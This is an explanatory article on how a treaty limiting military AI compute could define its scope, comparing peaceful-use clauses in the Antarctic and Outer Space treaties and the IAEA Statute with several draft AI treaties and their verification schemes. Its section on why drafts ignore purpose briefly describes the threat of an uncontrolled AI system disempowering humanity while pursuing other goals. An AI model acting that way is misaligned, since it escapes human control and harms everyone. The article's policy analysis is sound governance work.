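# Treaty limits on the military use of AI compute, and how their scope is defined

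## What would a treaty limit on military AI compute have to specify?

A treaty limit on military AI compute would be a rule of international law about what states, including their armed forces, may do with the computers that train and run advanced AI models. No such treaty is in force. There are only a few drafts and policy papers, mostly from research institutes and advocacy groups. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that describe enforcement in some detail. The drafts mainly concern the building of very capable models, whoever builds them. Whether they would also restrict an army that only uses a model someone else has built depends on how they define a few terms, and those definitions depend on how the technology works.

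### The hardware and what it does

Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of that capacity a task uses. AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. NVIDIA's H100 chip cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, and people in the field often express the capacity of other hardware in "H100-equivalents".

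Firms install thousands of these chips in data centres, which are groups of buildings that house computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a single rack of 72 recent chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. A ministry can run its AI on another continent with little added delay, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, while a language model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words.

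The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. A total in FLOP measures how much calculation a job took, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip can calculate. An H100 manages about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, on the equivalent of some 100,000 H100s. That would take about 58 days with every chip running at full speed, and longer in practice. Ten times as many chips would finish in a tenth of the time with the same FLOP total, so it matters whether a treaty limit applies to the total or the rate.

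Training sets a model's parameters from data. Developers usually begin with a long general run, called pre-training, and follow it with post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks or styles of response. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning. It also classes any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Training produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that runs to hundreds of billions or more in the largest systems. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, such as an answer, a translation or a staff rota. Using a model this way is called deployment.

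### Why the proposals regulate chips

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights or code can easily make another, and customs officers have no physical object to intercept. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the case for governing hardware instead. Large-scale AI work needs so many chips and so much electricity that others can detect it. Chips are physical, so their owners can deny people access to them in a way that isn't possible with algorithms. Computing power is also easy to measure and report, and few firms make the hardware.

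The last of these points has the firmest evidence. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that etch the finest patterns onto silicon. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. About 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A treaty could therefore reach a great deal of hardware through a few dozen companies and two governments.

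Detection is less complete. Satellites can photograph large outdoor cooling plants, and Epoch AI has built a public database of AI data centres that covers an estimated 46% of deployed capacity as of December 3, 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). That is a large share for outsiders to find without inspectors or spies, but it leaves out about half the world's capacity. Sales bans do not reliably keep chips out either. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls.

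A deeper objection is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend of about a threefold reduction each year. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains one of the fullest draft agreements so far. The draft restricts research on algorithms as well as hardware, because on that trend ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. So even supporters of chip controls treat them as temporary and insufficient on their own.

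Finding a data centre also does not show who is using it. Epoch AI notes that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies. A cloud company may serve thousands of other customers from the same site.

### The parts of a limit

A treaty limit on military AI compute needs a duty, which sets out what the parties must do or refrain from doing, and a scope clause, which sets out the places, facilities, objects or activities the duty applies to. It will almost certainly have exceptions. It also needs some means of checking compliance, because rivals will not take each other's word. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report on how states could monitor such agreements, defines verifiability as the extent to which the states involved can determine whether others comply, and argues that an agreement's political chances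 can depend on it.

The MIRI draft has all four parts. Its central duty bans training runs above a fixed number of FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for mid-sized ones. Its hardware rule confines any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to monitored facilities. Its exceptions let people keep using current models and protect narrow applications such as self-driving cars. To verify compliance, the parties would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory onwards and give inspectors continuing physical access to the machines. Someone also has to administer the treaty and settle disputes, so Koopmanschap and Barten count an enforcing institution as a component of any AI agreement.

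One weak provision can make the others ineffective. A one-sentence exemption for national security would exclude the armed forces, however broad the treaty's scope clause. A complete ban on "military use" would be hard to enforce if the treaty didn't define the phrase.

Drafters have three main ways to draw the scope:

- By territory. The clause names a country, a region or some other bounded area, and the duty applies to all the relevant chips or activities inside it. The Antarctic Treaty, whose preamble reserves a whole continent for peaceful purposes, is a model of this type.
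- By facility. The clause lists particular data centres, or describes a kind of site, and the duty applies to what happens there. A building in one country and a building in another can come under the same rule while their neighbours stay outside it.
- By amount of compute. The clause sets a number, either a total in FLOP for a training run or a capacity in FLOP/s for a cluster of chips. Whatever exceeds the number is covered, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

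### A hospital in the morning, a target list in the afternoon

Suppose a state rents capacity in a commercial data centre and runs a language model there, licensed from a private developer. In the morning, the health ministry uses the model to schedule operations and staff for public hospitals. In the afternoon, the armed forces use the same model, on the same chips, to sort intelligence reports and propose which buildings to strike. Other customers use the neighbouring racks at the same time.

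This is possible because large language models are general-purpose. Customers can adapt them to many uses, including military ones, according to the Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained paperwork for the contracts through a lawsuit and reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that it covers everything from logistics to "warfighting". US Central Command then used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

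The Pentagon has its own classified networks for such work, so the shared building in the example is modelled more closely on a case involving Israel. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review in response, and its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within the Israeli defence ministry. The evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, according to a passage quoted in Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. GeekWire reported that Microsoft also said its commitment to customer privacy kept it from looking at the content.

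Suppose a data centre uses a model to prepare a hospital rota in the morning and a target list in the afternoon. The country, building, chips and weights are the same for both jobs. Both are inference, so there is no training run to count. A scope clause of any of the three types would therefore cover both jobs or neither. A treaty that treats them differently has to name the forbidden purpose in the duty it imposes.

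If a treaty limits compute by purpose, someone has to verify that purpose. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper on how the United States could enforce its export rules, separates checks on where chips are, who is using them and what they are being used for. If the same chips switch from civilian to military work in the afternoon, a location check would find nothing wrong. A check on users might catch the switch if the army had its own account, but not if one state agency rented the capacity for everybody. Only a check on end use would directly test whether the work is military. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise lists verifying whether an industry such as healthcare or the military is using a system separately from counting or locating chips. The MIRI draft's monitoring of chips begins with whether they are doing training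 or inference, and the afternoon's military work would pass that test.

If the army first post-trained the model on its own reconnaissance photographs, a rule about training could apply to that training run, though the run might be small.

### Two aims that drafts tend to mix

The MIRI draft aims to stop anyone from building dangerous AI systems, because Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, whether the builder is an army, a company or a university. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development for similar reasons.

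Others want to ban certain military uses of AI systems that are otherwise allowed. Anthropic sought a limit of this kind in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the company wanted a promise that the military would not use Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets. It did not object to the model's existence or to the Pentagon having it. The dispute was over a contract, but a treaty clause could take the same form or be much broader. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) opposes military AI because it opposes weapons and war as such. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) criticizes company "red lines" about fully autonomous weapons for drawing attention away from the tools that help people choose targets today, as the model in the example does.

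The two aims are easy to confuse because the same worries motivate both. The UN board's brief gives the spread of AI into military systems as one reason to want verification, but it is mostly about chips, data centres and large training runs. Scher and colleagues include wars and the undermining of nuclear deterrence among the dangers that a halt would reduce. But rules based on the two aims would prohibit different things. The state in the example would not break a rule against dangerous systems at any point in the day, provided its model was lawful to begin with. If its health ministry instead set out to train an enormous new general-purpose model purely to improve medical care, a rule against dangerous systems would forbid the training, but a rule against military use would not apply.

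Scher and colleagues describe one case in which controls have to cover inference as well as training, which is when someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Even then, inspectors would be concerned more with what the model can do than with who is using it. A treaty can pursue both aims, but it would need a separate duty for each, and a scope clause that suits one may be useless for the other.

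## What do peaceful-use and waste clauses in existing treaties forbid?

Several treaties of the 1950s and 1960s reserve a place or a material for peaceful purposes. The Antarctic Treaty is a good example of how the parts of such a limit work together, because it also has a waste clause and its main rules take up only four short articles. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959. It now has 58 parties, according to *Antarctica as a Model of Global Peace*, published by the German political foundation KAS. Of these, 29 have "consultative" status, which gives them a full say in the treaty's meetings and the right to send inspectors.

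### Four articles of the Antarctic Treaty

Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959) reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes only. It prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. *The ‘Peaceful Purposes’ Principle in Antarctica* (Su, 2010) notes that the list is only illustrative, so other military measures could also break the rule. The article's second paragraph lets states bring in military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose.

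That exception arose because navies were already supplying the research stations, and private money could hardly cover the cost. When Su wrote, the Chilean and Argentine armies still ran some of their countries' bases, and the treaty doesn't limit what share of a station's staff can be soldiers. An army may therefore occupy a site in Antarctica as long as its work there is peaceful.

Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, whatever their purpose. The delegations had first agreed to ban only nuclear weapons and weapons tests. Four days into the conference, Americas Quarterly recounts, Argentina surprised the others by proposing to ban "peaceful nuclear explosions" as well, meaning blasts for scientific or industrial purposes. *Beyond Article V* (McGee and Shibata, 2026) reports that the United States and Britain wanted to keep that option but gave way to the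 Soviet Union, Argentina, Australia and Chile. The southern countries were worried about fallout and, Su adds, about other states using the continent as a dump.

The ban does not cover controlled nuclear reactions, but the waste clause has helped to discourage them. The United States ran a small reactor at its McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972, when it shut the plant down after a leak. Anyone who built another would have to ship the radioactive waste off the continent. Su gives this as one reason states no longer consider nuclear power a good option there.

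The Antarctic Treaty's ban on disposing of radioactive waste had a gap, because a state could claim to be storing its waste rather than disposing of it. A 1997 convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste closed this gap for its parties by forbidding shipments to the treaty area for storage as well as disposal. The legal status of nuclear-powered ships there remains unclear. Russia planned to send one with building materials for its Vostok Station in 2020, and only mechanical trouble stopped the voyage. McGee and Shibata found no public record of an environmental assessment for it.

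Article VI applies the Antarctic Treaty to everything south of 60° South, including the ice shelves, but preserves every state's rights on the high seas. Su tentatively concludes that navies may hold manoeuvres and test conventional weapons in those waters, although the same acts would be illegal on the ice. It is also unclear where the high seas begin. Seven states have claimed 85% of the continent, but other countries don't recognise the claims and the treaty doesn't settle them. If nobody owns the coast, it has no territorial sea, and the high seas start at the shore. Su doubts that this ambiguity matters much for peaceful use, because any state that exploited it would face serious political consequences.

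Article VII lets each consultative party appoint observers from among its own nationals to carry out inspections. Observers have complete freedom of access at any time to all areas of Antarctica, including stations and equipment, and to ships and aircraft loading or unloading there. Any consultative party may also inspect from the air. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) calls these inspection rights a breakthrough for their time, because the Soviet Union persistently resisted inspection of national facilities elsewhere.

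Each of these articles would be much weaker without the others. Article I allows soldiers and military aircraft in Antarctica, so their presence alone doesn't prove a violation. Article VII therefore obliges each party to announce in advance any military personnel or equipment it is sending, and observers can compare what they find with the announcement. Article VI covers every building within the treaty's boundary, so a government can't keep observers out of a hut by calling it a private laboratory. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, and observers can check for both without investigating anyone's purposes.

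By 2010, 18 states had carried out 43 inspections, and none had reported a breach of the military or nuclear rules. Su's list of the most serious weapons found includes emergency flares, two rifles that Polish scientists had last used in the 1970s to collect seal specimens, and an air rifle and air pistol kept for recreation at a Ukrainian station. But hosts usually get advance notice, for safety reasons, and Press and McGee report that inspectors have never visited some facilities. Some academics and think tanks also argue that inspectors could not detect equipment with both civilian and military uses.

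Su also notes that scientists can do peaceful research in Antarctica and an army can later use the results elsewhere. Su doubts that the treaty forbids this, and no inspection up to 2010 had examined the purpose of research. The problem would be worse for a peaceful-use clause on AI compute, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them to computers outside the covered area.

### Orbit, the Moon and nuclear assistance

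The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 borrowed much of this language but applied it more narrowly. Article IV, reproduced in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. Its peaceful-use clause covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, not the space between them. States must use these bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and may not build military bases, test weapons or conduct military manoeuvres on them, though military personnel may do peaceful work there.

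Conventional weapons and spy satellites are lawful in orbit. Cheng (1983), in *The Legal Status of Outer Space and Relevant Issues*, records that some delegations tried to demilitarise space completely and that both superpowers refused. States had also not agreed on where space begins. Belgium suggested a line at 100 kilometres in 1976 and the Soviet Union proposed one at 100 or 110 kilometres in 1979, while other governments wanted the law to depend on the type of activity or vehicle. The United States objected that most countries could not monitor such a boundary. Cheng suspected that the space powers preferred to leave the line vague so that they could later claim whatever height suited their armed forces.

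The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) restricts the use of the agency's assistance rather than the use of a place. Article II requires the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help "in such a way as to further any military purpose". A state that receives help with a project makes a promise with the same wording. This wording is broader than a ban on weapons, and on its face it would cover a reactor that powered a naval dockyard but was unconnected to bombs.

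The duty covers only materials, equipment, facilities and information that the agency provides or supervises, though, which is much narrower than its wording suggests. Under the Statute, the agency can apply safeguards to other activities only when states ask. A government that built everything itself and asked for nothing would have no such duty under the Statute alone, so later agreements had to extend safeguards to listed facilities.

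Where the Statute does apply, the agency has more power than the Antarctic observers. It can examine a reactor's design before approving it, demand operating records and send inspectors who have access to places, data and people "at all times". If a state breaks its promise and doesn't correct the breach, the agency's board must report it to the UN Security Council and can also cut off help and ask for the materials back. Parties to the Antarctic Treaty can only consult each other and, if all sides to a dispute consent, go to the International Court of Justice.

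The Statute also has a rule on by-products, such as the plutonium a reactor produces. The agency can require the state to keep this material in peaceful use under continuing safeguards, and to deposit any surplus with the agency so that the state doesn't build up a stockpile. Article V of the Antarctic Treaty treats radioactive waste as pollution, whereas the Statute's rule addresses the risk that someone could make weapons from by-products. Separate rules determine when safeguards on nuclear waste may end. Anyone who proposes a waste clause for AI would have to decide which of these dangers it is meant to prevent.

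### Non-military or merely non-aggressive?

None of these texts defines "peaceful". The strict reading is "non-military", which forbids even defensive military activity. The loose reading is "non-aggressive", which lets armed forces do anything international law otherwise allows, including preparing to defend themselves.

The United States began with something close to the strict reading. In October 1957, less than a week after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the American representative at the UN offered to reserve space for "exclusively peaceful and scientific purposes", with international inspection of launches. Grunert (2021), in *The “Peaceful Use” of Outer Space?*, reports that the Soviet Union rejected the offer and that the Eisenhower administration realised such a commitment could rule out reconnaissance satellites. By 1959 official policy called for a study of how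 to define "peaceful uses" in the way that best served American interests. In December 1962 Senator Albert Gore Sr. told the UN that peaceful meant "non-aggressive and beneficial", and that space activities should be judged by whether they complied with the UN Charter. Grunert finds similar language in every presidential space policy from 1978 to 2020.

Cheng, a professor of air and space law, thought it was wrong to read "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" for the Moon. The UN Charter already outlaws aggression everywhere, and Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies the Charter to all of space. If "peaceful" meant only "non-aggressive", the sentence reserving the Moon for peaceful purposes would add nothing. Cheng also relied on the Antarctic Treaty, which shows what "peaceful" is meant to exclude by banning "measures of a military nature". The looser reading could also weaken the conditions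 on nuclear technology that the United States had supplied to other countries for peaceful purposes, because a recipient could build a bomb and call it non-aggressive.

Gore argued mainly that a ban on everything military would be hard to apply because the same space technology often serves both soldiers and civilians. Cheng replied that American law already distinguished military from civilian activities, because the 1958 act that created NASA gave civilian work to that agency and weapons and military operations to the Department of Defense.

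For the difficult cases, Cheng took a test from a 1924 arbitration between the United States and Germany. In September 1914 the military governor of Paris requisitioned the city's taxis to carry troops to the front. The arbitrator held that the taxis were military equipment while they did this and stopped being military when their owners got them back. Under this test, whether equipment is military depends on its use at the time, so the chips in the shared data centre would be civilian while they scheduled hospital operations and military once they started on the target list. The test is harder to apply to chips than to taxis carrying soldiers, because nobody can see from outside what a chip is computing.

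The redundancy argument is hard to rebut where a treaty makes peaceful use a binding rule. It has little bearing on orbit, which Article IV doesn't reserve for peaceful purposes, and Cheng and Grunert agree that military satellites are lawful there. Grunert also accepts that the Moon must be used exclusively for peaceful purposes. Giannoni-Crystal (2025) argues that because the Outer Space Treaty permits self-defence, states could lawfully use their armed forces to defend their activities on the Moon. If governments come to accept that view, the strict reading will be somewhat weaker for the Moon, one of the places where the text best supports it.

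In practice, most spacefaring states have come to accept the loose reading for space, Grunert reports. In a statement to the UN, China called for space to be used exclusively for peaceful purposes but named weapons in space and an arms race as the main threat. In April 2024, China's defence ministry reaffirmed its commitment to peaceful use while describing the work of its military Aerospace Force, according to *China emphasizes commitment to peaceful space activities* (Mansfield, 2024).

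The European Space Agency (ESA) is a clearer case, because its founding convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes". Parsonson reports in *Europe in Space* that the agency, when asked about its growing defence work, said it and its member states had always taken the phrase to forbid only aggressive activities. But a space lawyer Parsonson interviewed said that ESA did no security or defence work in its early years and had adopted this more permissive interpretation over at least the past two decades. ESA (2025) described a new mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" as a historic change. The convention's wording didn't prevent any of this, because the governments that fund the agency also decide how to interpret the convention.

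The strict reading has lasted in Antarctica, where the treaty names the main military activities it forbids and lets rivals inspect each other. The drafting probably helped, but the parties also had few reasons to want bases there. If an AI treaty reserved compute for "peaceful purposes" without defining the term, the strict reading would forbid using compute to produce a target list. The loose reading would allow it for any state acting in lawful self-defence, which states at war usually claim to be doing.

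### Why Antarctica was an easy case

Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, explains why the United States was willing to sign the Antarctic Treaty. American officials feared that the Soviet Union might put nuclear weapons in Antarctica. They also thought that, because the continent was isolated, a concession there was unlikely to affect disarmament talks about places they cared about more. The treaty kept an already demilitarised continent as it was, so no state had to dismantle anything important or give up much of military value. Only twelve states signed, and a base or manoeuvre on an ice sheet is hard to hide.

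Later negotiations suggest that these conditions mattered. Orbit was useful for spying, and the superpowers banned only weapons of mass destruction there. The Soviet Union proposed demilitarising the seabed completely, but the United States got the 1971 treaty limited to nuclear weapons, arguing that this would be easier to enforce. The Soviet Union refused unrestricted inspection on the Moon, citing safety, and got visits by prior arrangement instead. People have proposed a similar treaty for the Arctic since 1959, but the Arctic includes Russian and American territory, and both countries' nuclear submarines have patrolled it for decades. States will sometimes accept a limit in populated places that matter to them, as when a 1967 treaty excluded nuclear weapons from Latin America, but that treaty doesn't restrict conventional forces.

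AI compute clearly fails the condition of low military value, because a ban on military use would require armed forces to give up something they already rely on in war. A cap on training runs larger than anyone has yet attempted would be closer to the Antarctic Treaty, because no one would have to switch off an existing system. Even so, governments would be giving up models they expect to be very useful, whereas in 1959 they expected little from a base at the South Pole.

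The number of actors depends on whom the treaty has to cover. The companies that make and own AI chips are at least as concentrated a group as the countries that explored Antarctica were. But far more customers rent the chips, and any of them might be working for an army, whereas the Antarctic signatories mostly had to answer for expeditions they paid for themselves.

Computing hardware is also easier to observe than its use. Outsiders can find many of the large data centres, and inspectors inside a building could count the chips. But an Antarctic observer who finds a missile store knows at once that someone has broken the treaty, while the racks in a data centre look the same whether they are processing hospital rotas or planning air strikes.

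*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop much of it, and that it is digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even where it doesn't transfer, because it can show in advance that a policy is likely to fail. Several of the works treat the supply of advanced chips as a counterpart to nuclear material, which is scarce and physical enough to control. The comparison is much more helpful for rules about who may hold chips than for rules about military use.

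### A small treaty or the main one

In April 2026 one advocate of a global ban on unsafe superintelligence used the Antarctic Treaty as an example of aiming too low. The advocate compared many of the dozen or so suggested AI treaties to it, because they regulate something about AI without ensuring that future systems don't cause a global catastrophe. The advocate didn't call such treaties a bad idea, but considered them a different project from the one that is needed and warned against letting them delay it.

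The advocate concludes that governments should start negotiating one or more treaties on superintelligence now and settle the technical details as they go. The advocate cites nuclear diplomacy, which produced a long series of partial treaties because states broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war. By contrast, talks on a pandemic treaty began in 2021 without a shared goal and, in the advocate's judgement, ended in generic commitments. The advocate also argues that detailed plans written before negotiations start tend to fail, as did the American Baruch Plan of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, and expects drafts such as MIRI's to have little influence on a final text.

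Article I of the Antarctic Treaty demilitarised a continent, so the advocate understates the treaty by describing it as a ban on nuclear tests and waste dumping. Musto shows that it also influenced agreements elsewhere. The Outer Space Treaty copied its language, American and Soviet officials treated it as a precedent for the seabed, and some diplomats and journalists credited it with building the confidence behind the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A modest AI treaty might also set a precedent and build confidence, particularly if it got rival governments used to inspections.

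This history also gives some support to the advice to leave details for later, since states signed the Outer Space Treaty without agreeing on what "peaceful" meant or where space began. The strongest states then settled both questions to suit themselves. That may be tolerable when the parties want the same outcome, as the advocate thinks they could on superintelligence. Governments have no such common goal on the military use of AI, so each would probably interpret any undefined word in a treaty on military AI however it needed to.

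## What do the draft AI treaties say about military use?

The main duties in the published draft AI treaties limit how large or how capable a model may be, and the limit is generally the same for an army as for a hospital or a software company. Because these duties don't depend on the word "peaceful", the drafts mostly avoid the argument over what it means.

Five proposals cover most of the range. The oldest is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose treaty text is titled Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended their own "conditional" treaty. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025, and MIRI published a shorter version, *Summary*, in 2026.

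*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, includes a treaty in plain English. The treaty would set up a joint project, led by the United States, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The newest proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, launched in July. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation and not a prediction.

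| Proposal | Main rule | Military bodies and purposes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Bans models above a size limit, and AGI at any size | Bans civilian and military use alike | A yearly conference of the parties, and later an international agency |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Puts development above a size limit under audit | The trigger is training compute | A network of AI safety institutes, which could pause development |
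| Scher and colleagues | Bans training above a size limit, and research towards superintelligence | Binds the state and everyone in its jurisdiction, with lighter checks at sensitive sites | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Forethought | Requires members to get approval for training above a size limit | Promises not to use AI to violate sovereignty | Members, with votes weighted by investment |
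| AI Futures Project | Prohibits rapid leaps driven by automated AI research | Its four basic principles don't restrict purposes | Governments, by bargaining |

### No peaceful-use clause

The compute-cap, MIRI and Forethought drafts set out treaty terms, but none contains a true peaceful-use clause. Like them, the other two proposals focus on how developers build models. Scholefield and colleagues would require audits of large models and of their developers' security and governance. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists Plan A's four principles as buying time, publishing research, spreading AI among many companies and countries, and keeping progress reversible.

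All five drafts mainly restrict capability for everyone, rather than the purposes AI is used for, and four of them use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead.

Article II of the compute-cap treaty forbids the development and use of AGI "for civilian or military purposes", so the ban applies whatever the purpose is. The explicit mention of military purposes makes it harder for an army to claim that the ban was never meant for it.

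The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, bases its preamble on that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which holds that the benefits of nuclear technology should be available to all parties "for peaceful purposes". Under the draft's preamble, parties instead undertake to cooperate on AI activities "when they steer well clear of artificial superintelligence". This condition doesn't distinguish military from peaceful use, so a model that picks targets can meet it.

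Two of the drafts limit the purposes AI may be used for, but only marginally. In Forethought's treaty, the project's members and any outside countries "in good standing" receive a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI "to violate any country's national sovereignty" or to persecute people. This is close to the "non-aggressive" reading of peaceful use. An army could still use the AI for logistics, for intelligence or in a war that its government described as self-defence. An outside country loses its good standing if it trains a very large model without permission or takes aggressive action against members, and the members vote on whether it has done so. The commitment might therefore not cover the countries with most reason to fear the members' armies.

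Forethought's summary of the plan gives the project a broader aim that includes preventing "destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology". That aim could have supported rules on military use, but the phrase doesn't appear in the treaty text. The treaty's preamble calls for "safe, secure and beneficial" AGI, and its definition of "safe" mentions rogue actors and bioweapons but not armies.

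The other limit based on purpose is in an appendix to the MIRI draft, which sketches one possible path to the full agreement. In the first stage, the American and Chinese heads of state would declare that they won't be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems. The declaration would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons.

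The pledge would restrict military use, but only narrowly, because it would permit retaliation and wouldn't protect military networks. Scher and colleagues describe the whole sequence as hypothetical, and the agreement's fifteen articles don't repeat the pledge. MIRI's summary leaves out the qualification about going first and describes the pledge as a commitment not to use AI for such attacks, which would be a much stronger promise.

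### Why ignore purpose?

The main argument for ignoring purpose, and the one behind the halt in the MIRI draft, is that an uncontrolled system is dangerous whoever owns it. Such a system might disempower humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, so an army that trained one purely for defence would run the same risk as a company that trained one to sell.

Scher and colleagues illustrate the point with the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That wording depends on the designer's intent, so it doesn't prohibit making such a device by accident. Scher and colleagues think that someone could make superintelligence by accident, so their draft also prohibits activities that materially advance towards it. It adds a legal presumption that any unauthorised development above the limits has "the aim of creating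 artificial superintelligence", so a defence ministry couldn't avoid the ban by showing that it only wanted better translation software.

An exemption for armed forces would also undermine a halt agreed between rivals. Scher and colleagues single out two threats to their agreement: countries that stay outside it and secret state-backed projects in countries that join. A military exemption would let a state claim that such a project was legal.

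This reasoning is persuasive if loss of control is the main danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and report that many put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. For someone who thinks the risk is far lower, the main danger from military AI is deliberate and effective use, which a limit on training size does little to prevent.

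The MIRI draft leaves existing military AI alone, because its permission to keep using current models does not exclude armies. An army that uses a permitted model in a shared data centre to produce a daily target list could continue to do so. The permission would cover any model that existed when the agreement took effect, so a later start would leave armies with better models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models wasn't obviously a route to superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old, and they accept that controls on inference would need more invasive measures.

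The compute-cap treaty is stricter. It bans the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system above its limit, and makes no exception for older models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed a limit of the same size by mid-2025. If the model in the shared data centre were one of them, both the army and the hospitals would lose it. The ban might also be impossible to enforce, because developers have published the weights of many such models. Because of this problem, Scher and colleagues say, they restrict further training of old models but not their use.

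Neither draft would do much to restrict a small, specialised targeting system. The compute-cap treaty might cover one through its ban on "other forms of highly dangerous" AI. It doesn't define that phrase, though it defines "dangerous" systems to include any that pose severe risks to global or national security. An effective targeting system is a national security risk to the country it targets, so governments could argue for a long time about what counts as "dangerous", as they have about what counts as "peaceful".

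### How the rules reach armies

A treaty binds a state, and the armed forces are part of the state, so a draft can cover armies without mentioning them. The MIRI draft relies on this. Each party agrees not to conduct training runs above the limits, and not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" conduct them. The first promise covers the army and the second covers its contractors. Naming the military, as the compute-cap treaty does, is safer because it leaves a defence ministry less room to argue that a general rule doesn't apply to it. Some proposals don't try to cover armies, such as *International Governance of Civilian AI* by Trager and others, which Scholefield and colleagues review.

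The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend applies to development above a certain amount of compute, which an army's training run can exceed as easily as a company's. But the treaty depends on auditors examining a developer's models, information security and governance, and armed forces are usually reluctant to let outsiders examine any of these.

The MIRI draft would affect armies most when they train models with a moderate amount of compute. Suppose the army in the example post-trained its model on reconnaissance photographs, using more compute than 16 H100s can supply in about a week. The state would have to report the run beforehand and give the agreement's technical body supervised access to the code and all the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If the army were American, a Chinese inspector could refuse approval,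 and the technical body would share information about the run with China.

The draft gives some protection to secrets. Inspectors can't take data away, and Scher and colleagues list classified data among the material they want to keep from leaking. Even so, either army would probably keep such runs below the reporting limit or do without them. None of these rules mentions armies, but they could restrict military AI more than the first-stage pledge on cyberattacks would.

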